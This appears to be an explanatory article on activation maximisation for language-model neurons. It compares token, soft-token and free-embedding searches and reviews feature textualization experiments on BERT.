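# Continuous and discrete input optimisation for language model neurons

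## Neurons, tokens and the search for the most activating input

Activation maximisation is a method for studying a trained neural network one neuron at a time. A researcher picks a neuron, freezes the network's weights, and gradually changes the input to raise the neuron's activation, the single number it computes, as much as possible. The final input is evidence about what the neuron responds to. The method began with image networks, where the result is a picture that people can inspect. It is harder to apply to language models because text is made of discrete words, and slightly changing the vector that represents a word usually gives a vector that matches no word. The search can either allow such vectors or use only real words, and the two approaches can find quite different inputs for the same neuron.

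### From a word to an activation

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, has 30,522 of them. Each token has an index in that list, and one can write the index as a one-hot vector $x$: as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the token's place and 0 everywhere else. The model also holds an embedding matrix $M$ with one row per token. Multiplying the two picks out a single row,

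$$e = xM,$$

and that row is the token's embedding, a list of 768 ordinary numbers in BERT's case. For a text of several tokens, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, stack the one-hot vectors into a matrix $X$ and write $E = XM$.

In practice, software looks up the row instead of doing the multiplication. The result is the same, but as Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins point out in *ADAPT* (2025), only the multiplication is differentiable. A lookup accepts only whole row numbers, so it has no derivative. In the product, the entries of $x$ can vary continuously, and the gradient gives the effect on the neuron of a small change in each of the 30,522 entries.

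BERT adds two more vectors to $e$, one for the token's position and one for the text segment it belongs to, as Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, describe. The sum then goes into the first of 12 layers. BERT is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give a convenient notation for what a transformer's layers do. In layer $i$ an attention block moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block then works on each position separately. Both add their results, $a^{(i)}$ and $m^{(i)}$, to a running total that researchers call the residual stream:

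$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}, \qquad r^{(0)} = e.$$

The feed-forward block has an inside that matters here. It expands its input into a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each entry, and shrinks the result back to the old width. Leaving out details such as biases and gates,

$$h = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\, r), \qquad m = W_{\text{out}}\, h.$$

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each vocabulary token, and a softmax turns those scores into probabilities.

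### What counts as a neuron

Researchers have used the word "neuron" for several of these quantities. The most common meaning today is a hidden unit of the feed-forward block, one entry $h_k$ of the vector $h$. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, use the word this way, for the value after the nonlinearity. So do Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, who searched for inputs to neurons of Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. A hidden unit affects the rest of the network by adding its activation times a constant vector, its column of $W_{\text{out}}$, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, base their treatment of neurons on this fact. Activation maximisation deals only with which inputs make $h_k$ large.

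Baeumel and colleagues mean something else. Their neurons are coordinates of the feed-forward block's output, the entries $m_j$, which they read off before the layer's final normalisation step. BERT has 768 of these in each of its 12 layers, so 9,216 in all for a given token position. Written out, a coordinate is

$$m_j = \sum_k (W_{\text{out}})_{jk}\, h_k,$$

a weighted sum over every hidden unit in the layer.

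Output units are the easiest targets to interpret, since each unit in a language model's last layer gives the score for a known word. Poerner and colleagues worked with Imaginet, a small recurrent network (one that reads a sentence word by word and carries a state vector along), and their targets included its output units for "umbrella" and "left". A researcher who optimises an input for the "umbrella" unit has a fair idea of what the result should be. Thompson and colleagues also optimised for output words, but their objective was the gap between the target word's logit and the highest logit among the other words.

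Finally, many recent studies replace neurons altogether. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron, the obvious unit of computation, is a poor unit for human understanding, and the usual complaint is that a single neuron often fires on inputs that have nothing to do with each other. The proposed substitute is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It takes a vector $r$ from inside the language model and computes a much longer one,

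$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(r - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big),$$

where $g$ is traditionally the function that sets negative numbers to zero. Training pushes the autoencoder to rebuild $r$ from $f$ while keeping most entries of $f$ inactive. Each entry is an SAE latent, and one can maximise its activation just as one would a neuron's. Cardoso and colleagues did so for latents in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Whether the detour is necessary is now in dispute: Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the evidence against neurons was largely misread and that researchers can study the network's own units directly.

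A result for one of these targets need not hold for another. The clearest evidence comes from Arora and colleagues, who looked for the smallest set of units that still lets Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb ("are" after "The parents") when every other unit is fixed at its average value. The sets were about 100 times smaller for hidden units than for coordinates of the feed-forward output. They hypothesise that the nonlinearity, because it acts on each hidden unit separately, favours computations that align with individual units. Nothing comparable singles out the coordinates of $m$. If this is right, failing to find a word that describes $m_j$ in BERT is weak evidence about the hidden units that feed into it.

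The targets also differ in the values they can take. Poerner and colleagues' network passes its hidden state through a tanh function, which levels off at 1. Driving a single hidden unit to this limit was too easy to be informative, so they maximised the average over groups of units. A logit has no upper limit. An SAE latent is zero on most text by design, and some latents may activate on only one token in the vocabulary. In the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, hidden units exert most of their influence at both ends of their range, above the 97th percentile and below the 3rd, and a search that only maximises will never reach the negative end. The choice of position also matters because a transformer computes each neuron separately at every token. Cardoso and colleagues score a latent at the last token of the prompt, whereas Baeumel and colleagues optimise a single token and read the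 neuron at that token's position.

### Climbing the gradient

The name and the basic recipe come from a technical report on image networks, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. Let $f(z)$ now stand for the activation of the chosen unit on input $z$, with all weights fixed. They look for

$$z^* = \arg\max_{\|z\| = \rho} f(z),$$

the input of a given length $\rho$ on which the unit is most active. The search itself is gradient ascent. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, write the update as

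$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\, \frac{\partial f(z)}{\partial z},$$

with a step size $\eta$. This is ordinary neural network training with the roles swapped: the weights stay still and the input moves.

For a unit in the first layer, Erhan and colleagues take the activation to be the sum before the nonlinearity, $f(z) = w \cdot z + b$. Its gradient is $w$ everywhere, so without a bound on the length of $z$, the search could keep raising the activation by making $z$ longer. With the length bounded by $\rho$, the most activating input is $z^* = \rho\, w / \|w\|$, which is the unit's weight pattern, rescaled. No such formula exists for deeper layers, so the search has to use gradient ascent.

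Erhan and colleagues started from random pixels, adjusted them to increase a unit's activation, rescaled the image to the average length of the images in the dataset, and repeated until the activation stopped growing by much. They tried nine random starts per unit, on networks they had trained on handwritten digits and on small patches of natural images. For third-layer units, most starts led to roughly the same pattern, although they had expected the starting point to matter because a function this complicated could easily have many separate peaks.

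Unconstrained search worked less well on larger image networks. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) studied GoogLeNet, a network for recognising objects in photographs. They found that an unconstrained search fills the image with fine-grained noise that strongly activates the network but does not occur in photographs. To get recognisable pictures, they had to constrain the search, for example by penalising fine detail or by jittering and rotating the image between steps. They placed such methods on a spectrum from no constraint to using real images from a dataset. More realistic images carry a greater risk of mistaking something that merely accompanies the cause of the network's response for the cause itself.

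Feature visualisation is harder to apply to text because tokens are discrete. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), who tried to apply it to BERT in *What does BERT dream of?*, illustrate the difficulty with colour. A pixel can change from green to red in small steps, each of which is also a colour, but the word "green" cannot change gradually into the word "red" because no token lies between them. The network can still compute an activation for the midpoint of their embeddings, $\tfrac{1}{2}(e_{\text{green}} + e_{\text{red}})$, but Bäuerle and Wexler note that an unconstrained vector often cannot be mapped back to a token.

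An alternative to using gradients is to try every token in the vocabulary. This works for a single position, and Baeumel and colleagues did it with BERT's 30,522 tokens. Five positions allow $30{,}522^5$ sequences, about $2.6 \times 10^{22}$, which is too many to try.

### Searching text that already exists

Dataset search, the usual alternative to optimisation, runs the model over a large body of text, records the neuron's activation at each token, and keeps the passages where it was highest. Thompson and colleagues scanned 500 million tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text, while Tigges and colleagues used a corpus of 10 billion. The search returns only passages that a person might plausibly encounter. It also shows what activates the neuron weakly or moderately, which Olah and colleagues consider a big advantage because an optimiser generally produces one extreme example.

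A corpus search can find only texts that are already in the corpus. Poerner and colleagues point out that if all the top passages for a neuron are grammatical, the neuron may depend on syntax, or the corpus may simply have no ungrammatical sentences that would activate it. They also imagine a neuron that responds to both food words and sports words. Few captions or articles mix the two, so the top passages may show only one of them. Even a very large corpus has this limitation. In the experiments of Tigges and colleagues, a model used a short description of a neuron to write text that activated it more strongly than anything in the 10 billion tokens.

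The choice of corpus can also change what a neuron seems to represent. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists this among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons. Baeumel and colleagues recount the best-known example, a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which BERT neurons seemed to represent a clear concept in one dataset and an unrelated one in another.

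Dataset search also cannot separate features that always occur together, such as a topic and the language of the text, an example Cardoso and colleagues mention. If every recipe in the corpus is in French, no passage can distinguish a neuron for recipes from a neuron for French. An optimiser can at least try a recipe in another language, which is what Olah and colleagues mean when they say that optimisation separates causes from correlates. Erhan and colleagues had raised a more basic version of the problem in 2009, which is that a researcher who has the top examples must still decide how many to keep, what they have in common, and which part of each one mattered.

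Whether scanning a corpus or optimising an input takes less compute depends on how many neurons one wants to study. A scan takes a lot of compute, but a single pass can record thousands of neurons, so the compute per neuron is small. Optimisation starts again for each target. A single run took Thompson and colleagues about 200 seconds on one graphics processor, and Cardoso and colleagues about 80 seconds in good conditions. The autoencoders that Cardoso and colleagues used have roughly 16,000 latents each, so at 80 seconds per latent a single layer would take about 15 days of processor time, and Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers. Studies that optimise tend to work with samples. Cardoso and colleagues used 486 latents, and Baeumel and colleagues used a random tenth of BERT's 9,216 output coordinates. Optimisation takes much less compute than a scan for someone studying one neuron, or a new combination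 of latents that no earlier scan recorded.

### Where the search may go

Optimisation methods differ in which inputs they allow the search to visit. A free embedding search applies gradient ascent to the embedding vectors $E$ and lets them take any value, even one far from every token's embedding. A search over softened one-hot vectors replaces each row of $X$ with non-negative weights that sum to 1, so the model receives a weighted average of token embeddings. The search can gradually concentrate these weights on a single token. A token search scores only sequences of real tokens. It may use the gradient, but only to guess which replacements are worth trying.

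## Why a free search can always reach a higher activation

The three kinds of search cover larger and larger parts of the same space. For a single position, a token search can try only the $V$ rows of $M$, the token embeddings $t_1, \dots, t_V$. In BERT these are 30,522 points in a space of 768 dimensions. Softened one-hot vectors add every weighted average of those points,

$$pM = \sum_{i=1}^{V} p_i\, t_i, \qquad p_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i} p_i = 1.$$

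The averages fill the convex hull of the embeddings, which is the smallest region that contains all the embeddings and every straight line between two of its points. *Beyond Hard Masks* (2026), a paper on models that write by refining a whole text step by step, uses the term "soft token" for a vector in this region. A free embedding search can go anywhere inside or outside the hull.

A larger region cannot have a lower maximum, because it still contains the best input from the smaller one. With $f(e)$ for the neuron's activation on the vector $e$, and $d$ for the number of dimensions,

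$$\max_{i} f(t_i) \;\le\; \max_{e \,\in\, \text{hull}} f(e) \;\le\; \sup_{e \,\in\, \mathbb{R}^{d}} f(e).$$

The last term is a supremum, the smallest upper bound on the activation, because the activation may have no maximum over the whole space.

Longer inputs work in essentially the same way. Each position gets its own set of weights, and *Efficient Reasoning with Flow Language Models* (2026) describes the allowed weights as a many-sided solid whose corners are exactly the sequences of real tokens. The same three options also come up in other problems. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) searches over softened one-hot vectors, instead of real tokens or free embeddings, to recover the text that produced a given output.

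The inequalities guarantee only that the free search reaches an activation at least as high as the best token's, but it nearly always reaches a strictly higher one. In BERT, the gradient of $f$ at the embedding of a neuron's best token has 768 entries, and unless all of them are zero, a small enough step along the gradient raises the activation. Nothing in training pushes a token's embedding to a point where a neuron's gradient is exactly zero. The main exceptions are neurons on a flat stretch of their nonlinearity, such as a ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero) that no token activates.

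This argument applies to true maxima. Gradient ascent from a random start may stop at a local peak where the activation is lower than the best token's. Starting the free search at the best token and keeping the highest activation found rules this out.

### When a mixture cannot beat a word

For some neurons the hull offers nothing that the tokens do not. A function is convex if its value at a weighted average of points is never more than the same weighted average of its values. For a convex $f$,

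$$f\Big(\sum_i p_i t_i\Big) \;\le\; \sum_i p_i f(t_i) \;\le\; \max_i f(t_i),$$

where the second step holds because an average cannot exceed its largest member. So no mixture activates the neuron more than the best single token does.

The simplest neuron of this kind computes $\text{ReLU}(w \cdot e + b)$ directly from the embedding. This function is convex because the inner part is linear and ReLU is convex and never decreases. The same result holds for any nonlinearity that peaks at one end of every interval, even if it isn't convex, because $w \cdot e + b$ ranges over the hull between its lowest and highest values on real tokens. Tanh and GELU, the smooth relative of ReLU that BERT uses, both meet this condition.

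The result also holds for several positions if $f$ is convex in each position's vector while the others stay fixed, because we can then move the positions to real tokens one at a time without lowering the activation. For example, a neuron that adds up evidence from two words, $\text{ReLU}(u \cdot e^{(1)} + v \cdot e^{(2)} + b)$, is convex in both vectors together, and therefore in each one separately, so some pair of real tokens maximises it.

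However, not every token can be the best input for a linear neuron. *Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) proved this for the output layer of a language model, which scores each word by the dot product of its vector with a prediction vector. For any prediction vector, a word whose vector lies inside the hull of the others scores below some word on the hull's surface. The proof also applies to a neuron that computes $w \cdot e$, since this is a dot product too.

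In models of realistic size, this may not exclude many tokens. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, checked the output layers of seven language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, and found that every token could get the highest score. With 10,000 random word vectors, they expect this to hold above about 30 dimensions. Their result is about output weights, and BERT's output layer also adds a bias to each word's score, so the result only suggests that the same is true of BERT's input embeddings. It applies directly to GPT-2's input embeddings, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output and has no output bias. Every GPT-2 token is therefore a corner of the hull, and for each one there is some linear neuron that it activates more than any other token does.

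### Where mixtures gain

Consider a vocabulary of two words in two dimensions, $A = (1, 0)$ and $B = (0, 1)$, and a neuron that computes the smaller of the two coordinates. ReLUs can build it:

$$\min(e_1, e_2) = e_1 - \text{ReLU}(e_1 - e_2).$$

One layer computes the ReLU and a later layer subtracts it. The subtraction breaks convexity because the negative of a convex function is concave, and a concave function can peak between the endpoints of a line segment.

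| Input | Vector | Length | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Word B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Equal mixture of A and B | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Free vector as long as a word | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 0.71 |
| Longer free vector | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1 |

The neuron detects two properties at once, and each word has only one of them, so a token search would find nothing that activates it. The best mixture reaches 0.5, because the weights must sum to 1 and raising one coordinate therefore lowers the other. A free search doesn't have this constraint, so it reaches 1 at $(1,1)$ and, since this toy model sets no upper bound, can continue to $(2,2)$ and beyond.

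Averaging also shortens vectors. An equal mixture of $n$ perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a mixture of 100 such vectors has length 1/10. Although the hull contains many directions that no single word has, it often contains only short vectors in those directions.

A transformer has several ways to produce neurons like this one. Each feed-forward block adds and subtracts the outputs of its nonlinearities, and the next block applies new ones to the result. Attention can also produce such neurons, because it gives each position a weighted average of vectors from all positions, with weights computed from those same vectors. Changing $e$ therefore changes both the weights and the vectors they multiply, and a product of two convex functions need not be convex. For example, the product $e_1 e_2$ is 0 for word A and 0 for word B but 0.25 for their equal mixture. Attention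 affects even BERT's first layer on a one-word input, because Baeumel and colleagues place the word between two fixed marker tokens, and attention mixes all three positions. Many newer models, including Llama 3.1, also have gates in their feed-forward blocks, which multiply two functions of the input.

Normalisation can give a mixture of words a higher activation than any of the words alone, even when everything after it is linear. Suppose the model rescales every input to length 1 before a neuron computes $e_1 + e_2$. Words A at $(1, 0)$ and B at $(0, 1)$ each give an activation of 1. Their equal mixture is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which rescaling turns into $(0.71, 0.71)$, giving an activation of 1.41. Without rescaling, the mixture would give exactly 1. The convexity argument doesn't cover the rescaled mixture because it lies on the unit circle through A and B, not on the straight line between them.

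### Long vectors and well-aimed vectors

The gap between the hull and the whole space exists even for a single linear neuron, without any of this machinery. Suppose the neuron computes $2e_1 + e_2$ and the vocabulary contains two words, $A = (1, 0)$ and $D = (0, 3)$, where D has the longer vector. The activation is 2 for A and 3 for D. Yet A is closer in angle to $w = (2, 1)$, the direction in which a vector of given length activates the neuron most. A is about 27 degrees from $w$, while D is about 63 degrees from it.

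The dot product contains both effects,

$$w \cdot e = \|w\|\, \|e\| \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. D has half of A's cosine but three times its length, and so it gives the higher activation. Demeter and colleagues derived the same trade-off for output words. In the small language models they examined, the lengths of word vectors varied widely while the angles stayed within a narrow range, which suggested to them that length dominated the scores.

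Mixing A and D cannot beat D alone, since the neuron is linear. A mixture with weight $p$ on A gives $3 - p$, which is highest at $p = 0$. A free search can use a vector of length 3, the same as D's, that points along $w$, which gives $3\sqrt{5}$, or about 6.7. If the model first rescales every input to length 1, A gives 2, D gives 1, and the free optimum gives about 2.2. So with the same weights, which word is the better input depends on whether the model normalises inputs before the neuron.

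### Optimising the weights or the embedding

A researcher can also drop the constraints on $x$ itself and let all 30,522 of its entries take any value. Poerner and colleagues tried this separately from a direct search over embeddings, and objected that the entries can grow very large or negative, unlike those of any one-hot vector from training. Baeumel and colleagues chose this method for BERT so that the search would leave the position and segment vectors alone.

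The first layer receives only the product $xM$, though, so the relevant question is which embeddings an unconstrained $x$ can produce. It can produce all of them if $M$ has full column rank, which means that its 768 columns are linearly independent. This would fail only if all 30,522 token embeddings lay in one flat subspace of fewer than 768 dimensions. For any target $e$, choose

$$x = e\,(M^\top M)^{-1} M^\top, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad xM = e\,(M^\top M)^{-1} M^\top M = e.$$

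Searching over $x$ therefore has the same supremum as searching over $e$. Many different $x$ give the same embedding, because adding any vector that $M$ maps to zero leaves the embedding unchanged, and such vectors form a space of $30{,}522 - 768 = 29{,}754$ dimensions. The size of a single entry of $x$ is thus poor evidence about the embedding.

The path of the search does change. Write $g$ for the gradient of the activation with respect to $e$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $x$ is $gM^\top$, whose $i$-th entry $g \cdot t_i$ is the effect of adding a little of token $i$. A step of size $\eta$ on $x$ then moves the embedding as follows:

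$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, g M^\top \quad\Longrightarrow\quad e \leftarrow e + \eta\, g\, M^\top M.$$

A direct search would have moved $e$ by $\eta g$. The extra factor $M^\top M$ stretches the step along directions in which the token embeddings have large components. With words A and D as the rows of $M$,

$$M^\top M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 9 \end{pmatrix},$$

so for the neuron $2e_1 + e_2$ a direct search moves along $(2, 1)$, while a search over $x$ moves along $(2, 9)$, much closer to the long word D.

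Both paths go uphill and stop only where $g$ is zero, because $M^\top M$ is invertible and so maps no non-zero gradient to zero. This is a case of what *Feature Visualization* describes as preconditioning. Searching in other coordinates changes the steepest direction and the speed in each direction, but does not move the optima. When there are several local optima, it can change which one the search reaches, so two runs that use different coordinates may end at different vectors even if they start from the same embedding.

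The equivalence depends on leaving $x$ unbounded. Limiting the length of $x$ confines the embedding $e$ to an ellipsoid that extends furthest in the directions where the vocabulary's embeddings are largest overall, which is different from limiting the length of $e$ itself. In the two-word example, the best $x$ of length 1 produces an embedding along $(2, 9)$, whereas the best embedding of any fixed length lies along $(2, 1)$.

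### What stops the activation from growing for ever

Without a limit on the input, a free search may have no highest activation to find. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studied this in image classifiers. A network of linear layers and ReLUs divides its input space into finitely many regions and is linear, up to a constant, within each. Any straight line outward from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the activation changes at a constant rate, so if it is rising, it rises without end. Hein and colleagues used this to prove that scaling up almost any input eventually makes such a classifier nearly certain of some class. They noted that the theorem does not apply to real images, because pixel values lie between fixed limits. Embedding entries have no such limits.

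One remedy is to limit the length of $e$ to at most that of the longest token. The three search spaces then stay nested, because a ball of that radius contains all the tokens and all their mixtures. Fixing the length at the token average, as Erhan and colleagues did for images, would exclude tokens of every other length, and the spaces would no longer be nested. For example, with the length fixed at 1, the best free input to the neuron $2e_1 + e_2$ gives an activation of 2.2, while word D, which has length 3, gives 3.

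BERT has a limit of its own. Once it has summed its three input vectors, it applies layer normalisation, as *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) describes. For a vector $v$ with average entry $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, this operation computes

$$\text{LN}(v) = \gamma \odot \frac{v - \mu}{s} + \beta,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned gain and bias for each coordinate, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, split the fraction into two geometric steps. Subtracting the average projects $v$ onto the vectors whose entries sum to zero, and dividing by $s$ gives the result a length of exactly $\sqrt{d}$, about 27.7 in BERT. Doubling $v$ doubles both $v - \mu$ and $s$, so the output stays the same. The gain and bias then stretch and shift this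 sphere, but according to *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) all outputs still lie within an ellipsoid of fixed size.

The activation of every neuron in BERT therefore has a finite upper limit, even in an unlimited search. The length of the optimised vector still matters, because BERT adds position and segment vectors to it before normalisation, and these do not grow with it. As the optimised vector gets longer, they contribute less to the normalised result and the activation levels off. When a mixture of many words gives a short vector, the position and segment vectors may supply most of the first layer's input.

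If BERT added nothing before normalising, only the direction of the input would matter, so being short would no longer put mixtures at a disadvantage. They could reach every direction between the tokens but none beyond them. For words A and B and the neuron $e_1 - e_2$, the best direction is $(1, -1)$, which no mixture with non-negative weights can reach. Baeumel and colleagues make the related objection that restricting the search to words misses any optimum between words or outside the cone of embeddings.

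Most models that write text from left to right normalise at a different point. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model normalises a copy of the residual stream just before each attention and feed-forward block and leaves the stream itself unchanged. Hidden units still have a ceiling because they read the normalised copy. But the outputs of the blocks also have ceilings, while the search can make the optimised embedding in the stream arbitrarily long. If the embedding is long enough, it outweighs everything that earlier layers have added at that position, and a hidden unit deep in the network reads little more than the embedding's direction. An SAE latent that reads the residual stream before any normalisation may have no ceiling.

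In BERT, vector length explains little of the higher activation that a free search reaches. Baeumel and colleagues compared each optimised vector with the embedding of the word that activated the same neuron most. The optimised vectors were on average 1.29 times as long (21.8 against 16.9) but activated the neurons more than 30 times as strongly.

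## What a free search finds in BERT

At a workshop in December 2023, Baeumel and colleagues presented an experiment testing whether single neurons in BERT stand for something that a word could name. A free search produces a vector that nobody can read, so they checked whether the vector lay near the embedding of a real word. This method, which they call feature textualization, found no such words for single neurons.

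### One free vector between two markers

The model was bert-base-uncased, the 12-layer version of BERT, without task-specific fine-tuning. The free input sat between BERT's two fixed marker tokens and began as 30,522 random numbers in place of a one-hot vector. Gradient ascent adjusted only this input. Each run took 5,000 steps, enough for the activation to settle.

The step size was 100, which is unusually large. Smaller values did not converge, and Baeumel and colleagues suspect that a single neuron has too little influence on the network. Normalisation may also play a part. Since BERT normalises its summed input vector $v$, making $v$ longer by a factor $c$ leaves the activation unchanged and shrinks the gradient:

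$$\nabla f(cv) = \frac{1}{c}\, \nabla f(v).$$

If the random starting numbers have a standard deviation of 1, the product $xM$ is about $\sqrt{30{,}522} \approx 175$ times as long as a typical token embedding. The gradient is then far smaller than at a real word, and small steps would barely change the vector's direction.

Baeumel and colleagues targeted 924 of the output coordinates $m_j$, 77 from each layer. For each one, they also tried every vocabulary token in the middle position and kept the highest activation. This search always finds the best token, but gradient ascent may stop short of the maximum, so the true gap between the two maxima is at least as large as the measured gap.

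### Thirty-three times the best word

The optimised inputs gave an average activation of 42.5, with a standard deviation of 10.2 across neurons. This is about 33 times the average for the best words in the vocabulary, which was 1.28 with a standard deviation of 1.9. Some gap was inevitable, but it did not have to be this large.

The figure of 33 is a ratio of two averages, and individual neurons must vary a lot around it. The activations for the best words have a standard deviation larger than their mean. If none of these activations is negative, at least one neuron must reach 4.2 or more with a single word, over three times the average. So a few neurons may respond to words much more strongly than the ratio suggests.

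The optimised activation also falls with depth. Baeumel and colleagues' fitted trend drops by 1.87 per layer, from an average of about 53 in the first layer to about 32 in the twelfth. The best word's activation falls by only 0.03 per layer, from roughly 1.4 to 1.1. Words therefore do slightly better in relative terms near the end of the network, but the optimised activation there is still about 29 times the best word's.

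### How close the optimised inputs come to words

Baeumel and colleagues compared optimised inputs with the vocabulary using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. They measured the vectors at the input to BERT's first layer, which in the standard design comes after the first normalisation step. If that was the case here, the vectors could not have differed much in length, so direction is the more informative measure.

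On average, the closest word had a cosine of only 0.124 with the optimised input. For comparison, the embedding of "sofa" has a cosine of 0.67 with "couch", 0.33 with "pillows" and 0.15 with "unit". Only about 100 of roughly 30,000 words have a cosine above 0.3 with "sofa", and roughly half of the vocabulary lies between 0.1 and 0.2. An optimised input is thus about as similar to its closest word as "sofa" is to a random word.

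Chance alone would produce a cosine of this size. The cosine between a fixed vector and a random direction in 768 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$, and the largest of 30,522 such values is about 0.15 if they are independent. Real word embeddings point in broadly similar directions, so they are not independent, and this lowers the figure somewhat. Still, the optimised inputs seem to be no closer to the vocabulary than random vectors are. In the last layer the average cosine rises only to 0.159.

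The closest words also look random. For one neuron in the first layer they were "fuscous", "sicilian" and "snails", and for another "triple", "slightest" and "serie". One neuron in the twelfth layer gave "contradictory", "cerambycidae" (a beetle family) and "conflicting". The similarity between the first and last of these may be a trace of meaning or a coincidence.

Baeumel and colleagues then checked whether the closest word was also the word that activates the neuron most. It was not for 99.7% of the 924 neurons, which leaves about three matches. Bäuerle and Wexler had seen a related mismatch in BERT. One of their neurons responded strongly to "for" in one sentence, but the words with the most similar embeddings barely activated it. If activation drops this quickly around a word, a vector at a cosine of 0.12 is almost no help in predicting how strongly the nearest words will activate the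 neuron.

A plot of the two main directions of variation shows the words and the optimised inputs in separate regions. Projecting 768 dimensions onto two cannot create a separation, so the two groups occupy different parts of the full space. One possible reason is that word embeddings share a common direction and so lie within a cone, while an unconstrained search does not keep the optimised vector inside it.

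### From single neurons to groups

Baeumel and colleagues tested whether a word corresponds to many neurons at once. They chose 100 target words, 80 at random from the part of the vocabulary in Latin script and 20 by hand to include common words. They ran each word through BERT on its own and picked the $k$ of its 9,216 neurons that the word activated most. Then they discarded the word, started from a random input, and maximised the average activation of those $k$ neurons. They reasoned that if the group encodes the word, the search should recover it.

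They ranked the neurons in two ways. Absolute selection takes those with the highest activations. Relative selection first divides each activation by the most that any word in the vocabulary can produce in that neuron,

$$a^{\text{rel}}_{w,i} = \frac{a_{w,i}}{a^{\max}_i},$$

so that neurons with a large range do not end up in every group.

| Selection | Neurons in group | Cosine with target word | Target is the closest word | Target is among the 20 closest | Optimised activation ÷ target word's |
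|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 10 | 0.015 | 1% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Absolute | 100 | 0.140 | 22% | 32% | 3.1 |
| Absolute | 250 | 0.198 | 36% | 59% | 2.3 |
| Absolute | 450 | 0.263 | 53% | 66% | 1.9 |
| Relative | 10 | 0.008 | 0% | 2% | 8.3 |
| Relative | 100 | 0.085 | 48% | 63% | 2.8 |
| Relative | 250 | 0.207 | 67% | 75% | 1.9 |
| Relative | 450 | 0.266 | 65% | 68% | 1.7 |

With 10 neurons, the search almost never finds the target word. With 250 neurons and relative selection, the target is the closest of all 30,522 tokens in 67 of 100 cases. The other nearby tokens are often related to the target. The search for "hilltop" ends nearest to "hilltop", "rooftop" and "horizon", and the one for "crowd" ends nearest to "crowd", "crowds" and "audience". When the search misses the target, the nearest tokens are often random and mostly contain symbols.

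The average cosine in these successful cases is only 0.207, so a low cosine on its own is poor evidence that an optimised vector is unrelated to a word. The stronger evidence against single neurons is that the vectors' neighbours are usually unrelated to one another, and the best word almost never ranks first among them.

The activation gap also shrinks, from 33 for single neurons to 1.7 for the largest groups. However, the denominator is the activation from the best word in the whole vocabulary for single neurons, but from the target word for groups. Some other word may well activate the same group more, so the gap for groups could be even smaller than 1.7 if measured against the best word.

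Baeumel and colleagues suggest that BERT encodes a word in clusters of 250 to 450 neurons, and that 450 may already be too many. The evidence for an upper limit is weak. Under relative selection, the success rate falls only from 67% to 65%, a difference of two words out of 100, and under absolute selection it is still rising at 450 neurons.

A larger difficulty is that the word itself determines which neurons go into its group. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that this may look circular. A toy model shows how much the selection can do on its own. Suppose each of the 9,216 neurons computes $u_i \cdot e$, where $u_i$ is a random direction of length 1, so that no neuron has any special connection with any word. Take a word and pick the $k$ neurons that it activates most. For an input of fixed length, their average activation is highest when the input points along the sum of the chosen $u_i$.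 Each of these directions leans slightly towards the word, since the selection favoured those that do. In the sum, the leanings add up while everything else partly cancels. If the word activates the chosen neurons $m$ standard deviations above average, then the cosine between the optimised input and the word is about

$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{m\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{m^2 k + 768}}.$$

For 10 neurons, $m$ is about 3.3 and the cosine is 0.36. For 250 neurons, $m$ is about 2.3 and the cosine is 0.80. So the search recovers the word even though the neurons in this network encode nothing, and it does better with larger groups.

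BERT's cosines are much lower than these. This is probably because its neurons are not linear, so a search with only 10 target neurons can find inputs that excite all of them in ways unrelated to the word. Each additional target neuron rules out some of those inputs.

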